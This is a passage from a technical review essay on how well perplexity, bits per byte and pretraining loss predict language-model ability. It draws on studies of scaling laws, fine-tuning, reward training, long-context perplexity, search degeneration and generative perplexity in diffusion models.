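The evidence on models from 2025 is harder to interpret. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) tested 56 open models, including the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 series. To calculate their score, they add a fixed correction to the bits a model saves per token and divide the sum by the logarithm of the computation needed per token. Among models of similar size, higher scores on English text correlated with higher MMLU scores, but the correlation was much weaker for scores on Chinese text or code.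 On exam questions in Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B got 52.0, gemma-3-12B got 61.1 and Qwen3-8B got 83.4, which matched the order of their series by information capacity in Chinese.

But this score mostly measures tokenizers. Yuan and colleagues themselves report a correlation above 0.98 between information capacity and the amount of text in an average token. Dividing their figures for compressed size by the length of the text gives ordinary bits per byte, and the order changes:

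| Model | Information capacity (higher is better) | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.229 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.205 | 0.679 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.178 | 0.687 |

GLM-4-9B has the best information capacity and the worst compression. The match with Chinese exam results may arise because companies that train on a lot of Chinese text also tend to design tokenizers that encode Chinese in few tokens. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a lower BPC still goes with greater ability.

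### One proxy checked against another

Huang and colleagues acknowledge using benchmark averages as a stand-in for intelligence. Their tests mostly involve short answers to questions about facts, code and mathematics, which cover a small part of the "wide range of environments" in the definition they quote from Hutter. A correlation with BPC cannot establish the tests' construct validity, that is, whether they measure intelligence.

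A strong correlation between two proxies also says less about the target than it may seem to. Suppose that low BPC correlates with benchmark scores at 0.93, and benchmark scores correlate with intelligence at 0.8. The correlation between low BPC and intelligence could then be anything from

0.93 × 0.8 − √((1 − 0.93²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0.52

to 0.96, which is the result with a plus sign in place of the minus. It is at the low end if BPC and the benchmarks share the same faults, for example if both reward memorised facts more than intelligence does.

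Shared scoring does not explain the 2024 result, although four of the 12 benchmarks partly measure prediction themselves. These four, which include MMLU in its cloze version, give a model credit when it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. They correlated with BPC at between −0.88 and −0.92, while TriviaQA, where models write their own answers, reached −0.95. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) does find a strong effect of scoring method in work on shrinking models' weights. The correlation between perplexity and accuracy was 0.77 on HellaSwag, where a model rates whole sentence endings, and 0.20 on BoolQ, where it rates a single token.

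Training compute is a more serious alternative explanation, because more training tends to improve both BPC and benchmark scores even if neither affects the other. The results on training for the test task fit this explanation. After the extra training, a regression on training compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores and 96% in GSM8K scores, and including a model's release date barely improved the fit.

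A defender of BPC can fairly reply that compute produces ability only through better prediction, because pretraining adjusts a base model's weights only to reduce its log loss. This explains the correlation, but other ways of lowering BPC, such as the article sorting used by Hutter Prize winners, need not bring the same abilities.

The direct way to separate the two explanations is to compare models trained with the same compute. Seven of the general models in the 2024 study have six or seven billion weights. Among them, the correlation between BPC and knowledge scores is −0.81, or −0.67 without Mistral-7b. Some relation therefore remains among models of about the same size, but seven models are very few, and their developers trained them on different amounts of text.

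Schaeffer and Koyejo use a cleaner comparison, with models that Meister trained in 2026. The models have the same number of layers and were trained on the same documents in the same order, and only the tokenizer differs. Across these models, BPB correlated only weakly with scores on grammar, mathematics and coding benchmarks, as the common-cause explanation predicts. Noisy scores can make a correlation look weaker than it is, but the grammar benchmark had the least noise and the weakest correlation. Still, changing the tokenizer is an unusual way to change BPB, and BPB changes made in other ways might track benchmark scores more closely.

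### Changing a model to improve its score

Huang and colleagues quote Goodhart's law in a footnote, but they apply it to benchmarks, which developers can train for. They recommend BPC partly because anyone can replace the test text with newer text, which helps against contamination. Newer text doesn't help if developers find ways to predict all text slightly better without improving anything else. The study's correlation can't show how often that would happen, because nobody built the models in it to win on BPC.

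Work on shrinking finished models provides some evidence, because engineers change a model directly and often use perplexity to check the result. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compares several methods of shrinking language models for financial work. Ranking the methods by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave the correct order for classification tasks but not for questions about numbers. GPTQ, the rounding method that many Parameter Golf entrants used, gave better perplexity than a rival method, AWQ, but worse results on every numerical test. Another method, Wanda, preserved much more of the models' classification ability than of their numerical ability, which largely collapsed. This difference can't be seen from a single perplexity figure.

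*CompressionBench* (2026) makes perplexity the target by having coding agents shrink a language model to fit a storage limit while raising its perplexity as little as possible. When the agent Opus fitted the model Qwen3.8 into 8 GiB, it first reduced the increase in perplexity from 6.17% to 5.89% by dividing the storage differently among the weights. It then reduced the increase to 5.00% by training the smaller model to imitate the original, and to 4.64% with further adjustments and training. Across the trained versions, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88% to 72%, while scores on the other benchmarks changed less. This is one model and one agent, but it is a clear case of causal Goodhart, because the agent slightly improved the model's predictions while making it much worse at arithmetic word problems.

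## Pretraining loss as a forecast of what a model can do

The agent that shrank Qwen3.8 was changing a finished model. Developers run a similar risk much earlier, when they use log loss to decide how to train a model. They measure the loss on held-out text (the validation loss) and keep the settings that lower it. They are therefore optimising validation loss well before anyone tests the model on a task.

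### Choosing settings by validation loss

Small models score close to chance on many benchmarks, so benchmark scores cannot separate a good small design from a bad one. Loss falls smoothly even at that size, and developers can extrapolate it with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the usual form to a collection of text called Dolma-3:

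loss = 1.35 + 205 ÷ N^0.283 + 16,597 ÷ D^0.435

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For 600 million weights and 12 billion tokens this gives 1.35 + 0.672 + 0.685, or about 2.71. Doubling the text would lower the loss to 2.53, and doubling the weights would lower it to 2.59. Either change doubles the computation, so the formula favours more text.

Finding such a law takes a lot of tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted one to models of 4 to 34 million weights. They found no law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size. The law was visible with 64 combinations but accurate only with 256. They then used their method to decide where in a Transformer to put the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network.

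*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) used validation loss to make several choices together for a 1.5-billion-weight model trained repeatedly on the same billion tokens. Processing fewer sequences per training step lowered the best loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Three further changes lowered it to 2.946: repacking the documents into new sequences on every pass, sharing one table of weights between the model's input and output, and shrinking that table during training. The best number of passes over the data rose from 20 to 32. The model's predictions of the right answers on HellaSwag also improved.

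Testing on held-out text guards against memorising, but a setting can still improve prediction while harming something else. Lourie and Cho's team deal with this by assuming a "perplexity-capability correspondence", meaning that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss.

### Equal loss on the same training data

The evidence for this assumption comes mainly from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, and compared each one's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. For any one way of training, the points lay close to a curve:

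answer loss ≈ K × (text loss − E1)^κ + E2

E1 and E2 are the lowest losses that a model can reach by training on that data, and K and κ set the curve's shape. The researchers changed one factor at a time and retrained from scratch to see whether the new models fell on the same curve. Changing the training text moved the curve a long way, changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it slightly, and changing the model size, context length or optimiser settings had almost no effect.

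They also compared Llama, a Transformer, with Mamba, a very different design. These models had about 420 million weights and had seen about 8 billion tokens:

| Training text | Model | Loss on the same kind of text | Average loss on five kinds of text | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
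| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two designs give similar results when trained on the same text. Across different training texts, the Pile models predict general text best on average, but the FineWeb-Edu models, which were trained on educational web pages, predict the correct answers far better. Average loss on general text is therefore a poor guide to choosing training data for these questions.

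Even with the same data, text loss predicts answer loss only approximately. The two FineWeb-Edu models, Llama and Mamba, have equal loss on their own kind of text but differ by 0.16 on the answers. A slightly smaller Mamba model had a text loss of 2.98 and an answer loss of 4.18, so a difference of 0.08 on text went with 0.30 on answers. At roughly that ratio, the gap between Llama and Mamba corresponds to about 0.04 of text loss. Min's last three changes together lowered text loss by 0.03. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that one of those changes, the shared table of weights, also explains why some public models strayed from the team's curves.

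The study's measure of "ability" is itself a log loss. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the Mamba models followed the curve but never scored above chance.

Qin and colleagues also tested accuracy. Their models had between 14 and 600 million weights, and they stretched limited training text either by repeating it for up to 64 passes or by adding paraphrases from a small language model. When they plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against validation BPB, runs of every size and both methods fell on a single curve. The same happened with the BPB of correct answers on harder tests such as GSM8K. Many of the paraphrases turned web pages into questions and answers, which could have served as practice for the tests, and this makes the result stronger.

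Exceptions are still possible. The runs cover such a wide range of losses that a shift equivalent to a few hundredths in loss would be hard to see. Qin and colleagues also chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, so the curve describes well-tuned models, not those a developer would have rejected.

### Predicting scores from smaller models

Developers also want to know how well a large model will do before they pay to train it, so they try to predict its task scores from the pretraining losses of smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data on such forecasts in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. After the scores were suitably transformed, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

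Nicholas Lourie and Kyunghyun Cho worked on both this paper and the 2026 one that relies on the correspondence. The two papers are consistent because the 39% is a finding about extrapolation, while the correspondence is about models that have already reached the same loss. Suppose accuracy on some task stays at chance until the loss falls to 2.5 and then climbs steeply. Nobody could have forecast the climb from models with losses of 2.8 and 2.6, but two models with a loss of 2.4 may still do equally well on the task.

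The model with the lowest loss may not be the best choice for a task, even if models with equal loss perform equally well on it. On some tasks, scores fall as models get better at prediction, or fall and then recover.

### After fine-tuning

Neither Mayilvahanan's group nor Qin's trained the models on the tasks before testing them. Most models in use have had further training, and among these the model with the lowest pretraining loss may not perform best.

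The best-documented case concerns weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, the shrinkage is one part in 10,000 per step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained otherwise identical models with different values, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. The last column gives the best value for the six tasks that required written-out reasoning:

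| Model | Training tokens per weight | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, weight decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave validation losses of 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064, which makes the third model's perplexity about 10% higher than the first's. Yet both models with higher loss did noticeably better after fine-tuning, so choosing by loss would have selected the worst of the three.

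Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay leaves a model's internal representations better organised. When models had stronger decay, a simple classifier using their representations was more accurate at separating positive film reviews from negative ones, and news stories by topic. These models also overfitted their training text less. These findings are correlations, and no group contained more than ten models. Lower loss still tended to go with better results across the whole study.

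This does not contradict Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who varied weight decay only between 0.033 and 0.1 and did no fine-tuning. It also fits with the Train-before-Test results, in which the BPB of public base models before extra training predicted their ranking after it fairly well. Those models differed from each other far more than Han's did.

Liu and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that two language models with the same pretraining loss can differ substantially on tasks, as *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The better model was in a flatter region of the loss landscape, where small changes to its weights raised the loss less. That may matter because fine-tuning consists of such changes.

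Training for longer also lowers the loss, but it can make a model harder to adapt. Springer and colleagues reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that a model with a billion weights did over 2% worse after instruction tuning when pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. They attributed this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining goes on.

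Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found a similar pattern in models that read molecules written as strings of symbols. They trained a model with 4.87 million weights for four passes through 42.4 billion tokens. Its loss fell throughout, but its results after fine-tuning soon levelled off. When they froze the model and trained only a simple final layer on top, lower loss went with worse results on 26 of 36 tasks. Measures of flatness did not predict the results either.

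These models fill in missing symbols in molecules, and this one was tiny for the amount of data, so the finding may not carry over to ordinary language models. In the same experiments, however, results on most tasks improved when Sagawa and Kojima lowered the loss by making the model larger. Whether a lower loss came with better results therefore depended on how they lowered it, as one would expect from causal Goodhart.

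### Lower loss without better scores

Fine-tuning cannot explain every disagreement. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) compared two Transformers with 3 billion weights each, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide one had the lower training loss.

| Test | Deep and narrow, 512 layers | Shallow and wide, 128 layers |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 67.0 | 68.3 |
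| HellaSwag (ending of a description) | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| MMLU | 52.9 | 51.5 |
| GSM8K | 38.1 | 35.3 |
| Average of 14 tests | 52.3 | 52.2 |

The wide model did better on the two tests most like text prediction and worse on exam questions and word problems. Chen and Wei conclude that lower training loss does not always come with better task performance in very deep models, and that depth may help with reasoning.

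The evidence for this is weak. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a gap of 2.8 points is only about one and a half times its standard error. The two models also had different learning rates. At the wide model's learning rate of 0.003, the deep design did clearly worse than the wide one, averaging 49.4, with 31.1 on GSM8K. It caught up when Chen and Wei doubled the rate. The comparison shows that a model with lower training loss doesn't always score higher, but it doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of the learning rate.

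Shivagunde and colleagues provide a better test. They compared ordinary training with five low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting the weights, or the changes to them, to a more compact form. They trained models of three sizes on the same web text and tested them on 11 tasks without fine-tuning.

A method called Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size. At 350 million weights it reached 17.40, against 19.58 for a method called CoLA. Yet CoLA's published scores average 43.4 on the 11 tasks, and Fira's average 42.8. CoLA's lead comes entirely from one test, ReCoRD, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence about a news story. Without ReCoRD, Fira leads by 42.4 to 42.2. Several other tests are too small or too hard to distinguish the models well. For example, the standard error on COPA is nearly 5 points, and every model scores close to chance on the logic questions.

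The comparison between CoLA and ordinary training is more revealing, because their perplexities are almost equal:

| Weights | Perplexity, ordinary and CoLA | ReCoRD, ordinary and CoLA | BLiMP (grammar), ordinary and CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.12 and 33.47 | 36.4 and 40.9 | 74.8 and 73.4 |
| 130 million | 25.09 and 25.79 | 44.0 and 49.6 | 76.0 and 78.2 |
| 350 million | 19.43 and 19.58 | 45.4 and 55.5 | 79.5 and 78.2 |

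On BLiMP, the published standard errors are about 0.15 points, so each gap looks significant, but the leader changes from size to size. The standard errors only account for the choice of questions, and Shivagunde and colleagues trained each model once, so the gaps may well come from luck in training. On ReCoRD, CoLA leads at all three sizes, by 4.5, 5.6 and 10.1 points, which luck is much less likely to explain.

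Here the studies do conflict. The models were trained on the same text, reached nearly equal losses, and were not fine-tuned, yet one scored 10 points higher on a large test. The most likely reason is CoLA's design, which replaces each large table of weights with two thin ones and a nonlinear step between them. This is outside the range of designs that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried. They had warned that unusual training methods might break the pattern, citing 2024 work by Saunshi and colleagues in which gradually deepening a model during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy.

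Loss was still the best single predictor in the low-rank study. Across 90 checkpoints, predictions based on loss correlated with average task scores at about 0.87, and adding eight measurements of the models' weights and internal activity raised this to about 0.9. As with the correlation across public models, these figures are high partly because the sample includes very weak models. Loss seems reliable for rejecting a bad design but much less reliable for choosing between good ones, which is what developers do when they tune to reduce loss by the last few hundredths.

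### What reward training does to prediction

Post-training further weakens the relationship between pretraining loss and what a model can do, because it replaces the training objective. In reward training, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward usually doesn't depend on how well the model predicts ordinary text.

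Suppose that 60% of the answers to some type of question on a web forum are wrong. A perfect predictor of the forum has to give wrong answers the same 60%. The table shows what might happen if reward training changed those probabilities:

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, common method | 30% | 90% |
| Right answer, rare method | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | 5% |
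| Accuracy when the model answers | 40% | 95% |
| Bits per answer on the forum | 1.30 | 3.07 |

The model becomes far more useful but compresses the forum much less well. The loss doesn't have to rise this much, or at all. If the model can tell a forum page from a question that someone is asking it, it can keep its old predictions for the page and use the new ones for the question.

Experiments confirm part of this account. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked the probability a model assigned to its own earlier solutions to mathematics problems, using 16 solutions per problem. During reward training, that probability fell for both right and wrong solutions. The model increasingly wrote solutions that were already likely under its original version. It improved on problems it had often solved before and got worse on those it had rarely solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*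 (2025) reviews other work in which post-training raised the main score and reduced the variety of answers.

Such narrowing doesn't always happen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared reward training applied directly to a base model with the usual sequence, which starts with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions. Reward training made single attempts more accurate in both cases. It also raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right when applied directly, but lowered that chance when it followed fine-tuning.

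In the same experiments, reward training left scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss, as pretraining does, but on a narrower set of texts. Lowering the loss on those texts harmed general ability more than optimising for a reward did.

These results are about solutions and benchmark scores, so they don't show how much reward training worsens a model's prediction of ordinary text. A model's BPB on web pages could rise while its benchmark scores stayed the same. To settle this, researchers would need to measure both BPB on ordinary text and task accuracy for the same model before and after reward training.

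Pretraining results can also hide what reward training will achieve. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) used a toy task in which a model sees d numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product. A share p of the training examples include worked steps, each wrong with probability η, and the rest give only the answer. A pretrained model that samples its replies is then right with probability

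(1 + p × (1 − 2η)^d) ÷ 2

With 20 numbers, worked steps in a quarter of the examples and an error rate of 0.1, this is 50.1%, which looks like guessing. At that error rate, pretraining seemed to have taught the models nothing about the answer, but reward training with a suitable algorithm and sampling method still produced models that solved new cases. It could build on the replies with worked steps, which were right very slightly more often than guesses.

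Reinforcement learning can also reward prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), a model reasons before predicting each token and is rewarded when the prediction is correct. Its accuracy on 200 held-out mathematics samples rose steadily with more training. But accuracy depends only on the model's best guess, so a model can become more accurate and still need more bits to encode the text if it is overconfident.

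## Perplexity on long documents and on machine-written text

A model can predict most tokens of a long document from the last few sentences, so its average loss or perplexity may not show whether it uses the earlier pages at all. Researchers also use perplexity to grade machine-written text, but a program can get a good grade by writing something predictable.

### Twenty tokens in ten thousand

Suppose a 10,000-token contract defines names and sums on its first page, and 20 later tokens depend on those definitions. Two models each average 3 bits per token on the other 9,980 tokens. One model uses the first page and gives each of the 20 tokens a probability of 1/2, while the other ignores that page and gives each a probability of 1/1,024.

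| | Uses the first page | Ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 9,980 ordinary tokens | 29,940 bits | 29,940 bits |
| 20 dependent tokens | 20 bits | 200 bits |
| Bits per token | 2.996 | 3.014 |
| Perplexity | 7.98 | 8.08 |

The second model fails on every token that depends on the first page, but its perplexity is only 1.3% higher. It could close the gap by saving 0.018 bits on each ordinary token, for instance by predicting punctuation slightly better.

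Real models show the same weakness. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, found that perplexity can stay low on very long inputs even though it reflects only how well a model handles nearby text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) lists three studies in which perplexity on long texts did not track how well the models understood them.

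### Scoring only the key tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, blame the averaging and propose LongPPL, which is perplexity calculated only on "key tokens". To find these, they have a strong model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, predict each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last 4,096 tokens or so. A token is a key token if

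ln p(with long context) − ln p(with short context) > 2 and ln p(with long context) > −2

The distant text must therefore make the token more than 7.4 times as probable, and the resulting probability must be above 13.5%. The second condition removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the whole document. Some invented examples:

| Token | Short context | Long context | Key token? |
|---|---|---|---|
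| A supplier's name, defined on page 1 | 2% | 60% | Yes |
| "of" after "because" | 70% | 72% | No, distant text hardly helps |
| An unusual adjective | 0.1% | 2% | No, still too hard |

Fang and Wang's team selected key tokens in 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, scored a range of models on those tokens, and compared the scores with the models' results on three benchmarks. LongBench mainly has realistic tasks, such as answering questions about several documents, while LongEval and RULER use artificial ones, such as finding one line among many. A good measure should have a correlation near −1 with benchmark results.

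| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by their gain from long context | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Key tokens only | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

They also trained models with extra weight on the tokens whose predictions improved most with access to distant text. After 200 steps on a collection of books, Llama-2-7B scored 46 on LongEval, compared with 24 after ordinary training, and 49.7 on RULER, compared with 42.7. This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers optimised something close to the new measure and the benchmark scores rose. However, the RULER gain was only 0.7 points with a different method of extending the context, and 200 steps is not much optimisation pressure.

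The best later check is *Cracks in the Foundation*, in which Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion weights on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then on 10 billion tokens with longer contexts. The models differed mainly in four design choices, such as whether some layers could use only nearby text. Scores on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Loss at the end of pretraining explained only 29% of this variation, and loss at the end of the long-context training explained 6%. The number of the four harmful choices a model contained explained 67%. LongPPL, in contrast, correlated closely with both HELMET and RULER. So models with equal loss on the same training data can differ in ability on long documents, though some developers assume otherwise.

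Ordinary perplexity can still be useful for comparing versions of the same model. The 2025 survey describes an experiment in which Lu and colleagues extended the context of Llama-2-7B in several ways. The versions' perplexity on government reports correlated with their long-document scores, probably because they all started with the same skill at using nearby text.

Key tokens are scarce and unevenly spread. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), they made up 1.42% of the tokens in a set of government reports, an average of about 466 per document, with a range of 6 to 7,127. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) leaves out documents with fewer than ten key tokens, because perplexity computed on so few can be enormous. LongPPL is also of little use on short texts. For short chains of reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains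 Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL and 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

Distant text also matters for other tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost every setting. The two findings are compatible if distant text makes many tokens slightly easier to predict and a few much easier.

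### A theorem about confident mistakes

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can get an answer wrong with almost no effect on its perplexity. The theorem is about a copying task, in which a model reads a string of bits and a stop symbol, then must output the same bits.

They assume a Transformer of the usual decoder-only kind with "compact" position embeddings, a technical condition that most common ways of marking token positions meet. The model always outputs the bit to which it gives the higher probability, and its probabilities never fall below some fixed positive floor. They calculate perplexity while the model reads back its own output. Suppose such a model correctly copies every opening stretch of some infinite bit string, always giving the right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.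 Then for any ε > 0 and every large enough length N, there is a string of N bits that the model copies wrongly even though

log-perplexity < −log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model copies the infinite string with complete certainty, γ is zero, and the log-perplexity of the wrong copies approaches zero as N grows.

The proof uses a 2025 result by Pasten and colleagues. If two long inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of the others, a model of this kind gives nearly the same probabilities for both. So if someone changes one bit of a very long string, the model still copies the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. Suppose it gives each original bit a probability of 0.99. Each correct prediction then adds 0.0145 bits to the total log loss, and the mistake adds 6.64. Over 10,000 bits, the mistake raises the average loss only from 0.0145 to 0.0152.

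Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that averages in general have this weakness. The share of bits copied correctly would also hide the mistake, because it would be 99.99%. The theorem compares two inputs to one model, so it does not by itself show that perplexity ranks two models in the wrong order.

Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose a cautious model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.72 bits per question. A bolder model is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999, so its average loss is 1.00 bits. The cautious model therefore has the lower perplexity, although the bolder one gives more right answers. The bolder model would have to be right about 93% of the time to match the cautious model's score. Someone who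 bets on the probabilities has good reason to prefer the cautious model, but someone who only reads the answers does not.

To see how often this happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy correlated at −0.94, so lower perplexity reliably meant more right answers. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. A score measured on familiar text may therefore be a poor guide to choosing a model for unfamiliar problems.

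### Why the most probable text is often bad

In all these tests, the model predicts a fixed text. A developer can also search for the text to which a model assigns the highest probability. One might expect this text to be the best one.

The most probable text is not typical of ordinary writing, and a weighted coin shows why. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence takes 51 bits to encode, compared with 88 for any one sequence with 70 heads. Yet 100 heads in a row almost never occurs, because it is only one sequence, while vast numbers of sequences have about 70 heads. Ordinary writing likewise contains occasional surprising words, which a search for the most probable text removes.

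*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) documented the effect in beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the most probable. Its output had far fewer distinct three-word sequences than human text, and in the paper's examples it got stuck repeating itself. Keeping more partial texts, which makes the search better at finding probable text, did not help. Drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities avoided the repetition. Drawing only from the most probable tokens at each step, a method called nucleus sampling, produced text closer to human style.

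Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable translation. On a standard English–German test, that translation was empty for more than half of the sentences.

The reason is that every additional word multiplies the probability by a number below one. A good translation of 20 words with an average probability of 0.7 each has a total probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 scores higher. Beam search usually gave acceptable translations because it failed to find the empty ones. In an experiment in Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), translation quality peaked when the search kept ten partial translations, then fell as a wider search produced shorter output. This is a clear case of extremal Goodhart, since probability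 was a useful guide only up to a point. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (Meister et al., 2020) reports that many researchers blamed a bias towards short sentences, while others blamed the models' design or training.

### A model that writes noise 99% of the time

A model can also predict text very well and still write badly when it simply draws from its own probabilities. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an example that goes back to van den Oord and Dambre. Suppose p is a model that writes good documents and q is a program that produces random bytes. A combined model makes one random choice before each document, using p 1% of the time and q 99% of the time. The probability it gives to a real document x is

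0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x)

so it needs at most log2 100, or 6.64, more bits than p. On a document of 1,000 bytes, that is 0.0066 bits per byte. On 10,000 bytes it is 0.00066, which is less than the gap between the last two records in Parameter Golf. Yet 99 out of 100 documents that the model writes are noise.

The penalty is so small because the combined model chooses between p and q only once per document. Suppose p gives each byte of a real document a probability of 1/2, while q, the noise model, gives it 1/256. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of q, but each real byte multiplies the odds for p by 128. After two bytes they are about 165 to 1 in favour of p, and from then on the combined model's predictions are almost identical to p's.

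This also makes the example less relevant to ordinary use, because a user's question already supplies dozens of real bytes, and the combined model would then nearly always answer as p does. It fails when it has to generate text without a prompt, which is how researchers often test diffusion language models.

### Grading a generator with another model

A diffusion language model starts with a text that is entirely masked or noisy and fills in or corrects many tokens at each step, which could be faster than writing one token at a time. The model can arrive at the same text by a huge number of routes, and calculating the text's exact probability is usually impossible because it requires summing over all of them. Researchers can calculate an upper limit on the log loss instead. However, *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, of two models, the one with the lower limit may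 have the higher true loss.

Many papers therefore report generative perplexity. The diffusion model writes some texts, and another model, usually GPT-2 large, calculates how predictable they are. This reverses the usual roles, because the model under test now supplies the text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set out the consequence:

log generative perplexity = (entropy of the generator + its divergence from the scorer) ÷ length

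In ordinary perplexity, the entropy term is the entropy of the human text, which is the same for every model. When a scoring model measures the perplexity of machine-written text, the term is the generator's own entropy, so a generator can lower its score by writing less varied text. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) calculate in *Generative Frontiers* that cutting entropy by δ nats per token, at the same divergence, multiplies the perplexity by e^(−δ). A cut of 0.3 nats lowers it by 26%. A generator gets the best possible score by always writing the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

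Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* that common programs for masked diffusion models accidentally chose rare tokens too seldom. The programs drew random numbers with 32-bit precision, which was too coarse to reach the rarest outcomes. This had the same effect as lowering the temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely. Earlier papers had reported that diffusion models beat ordinary ones on generative perplexity, and Zheng's team attribute that lead to the fault.

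Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, measured how much such settings matter, using one model, MDLM, with its weights unchanged:

| Settings, 1,024 steps | Generative perplexity | Variety of tokens within a text (entropy in nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, temperature 1 | 107.1 | 5.63 |
| 32-bit, temperature 1 | 42.5 | 5.33 |
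| 32-bit, temperature 0.9 | 21.8 | 5.01 |

Perplexity fell by four-fifths without any training, and the text got somewhat better. When a language model judged groups of eight outputs, the quality score rose from 5.15 to 5.47 out of 10 and the score for varied content rose from 8.07 to 8.75.

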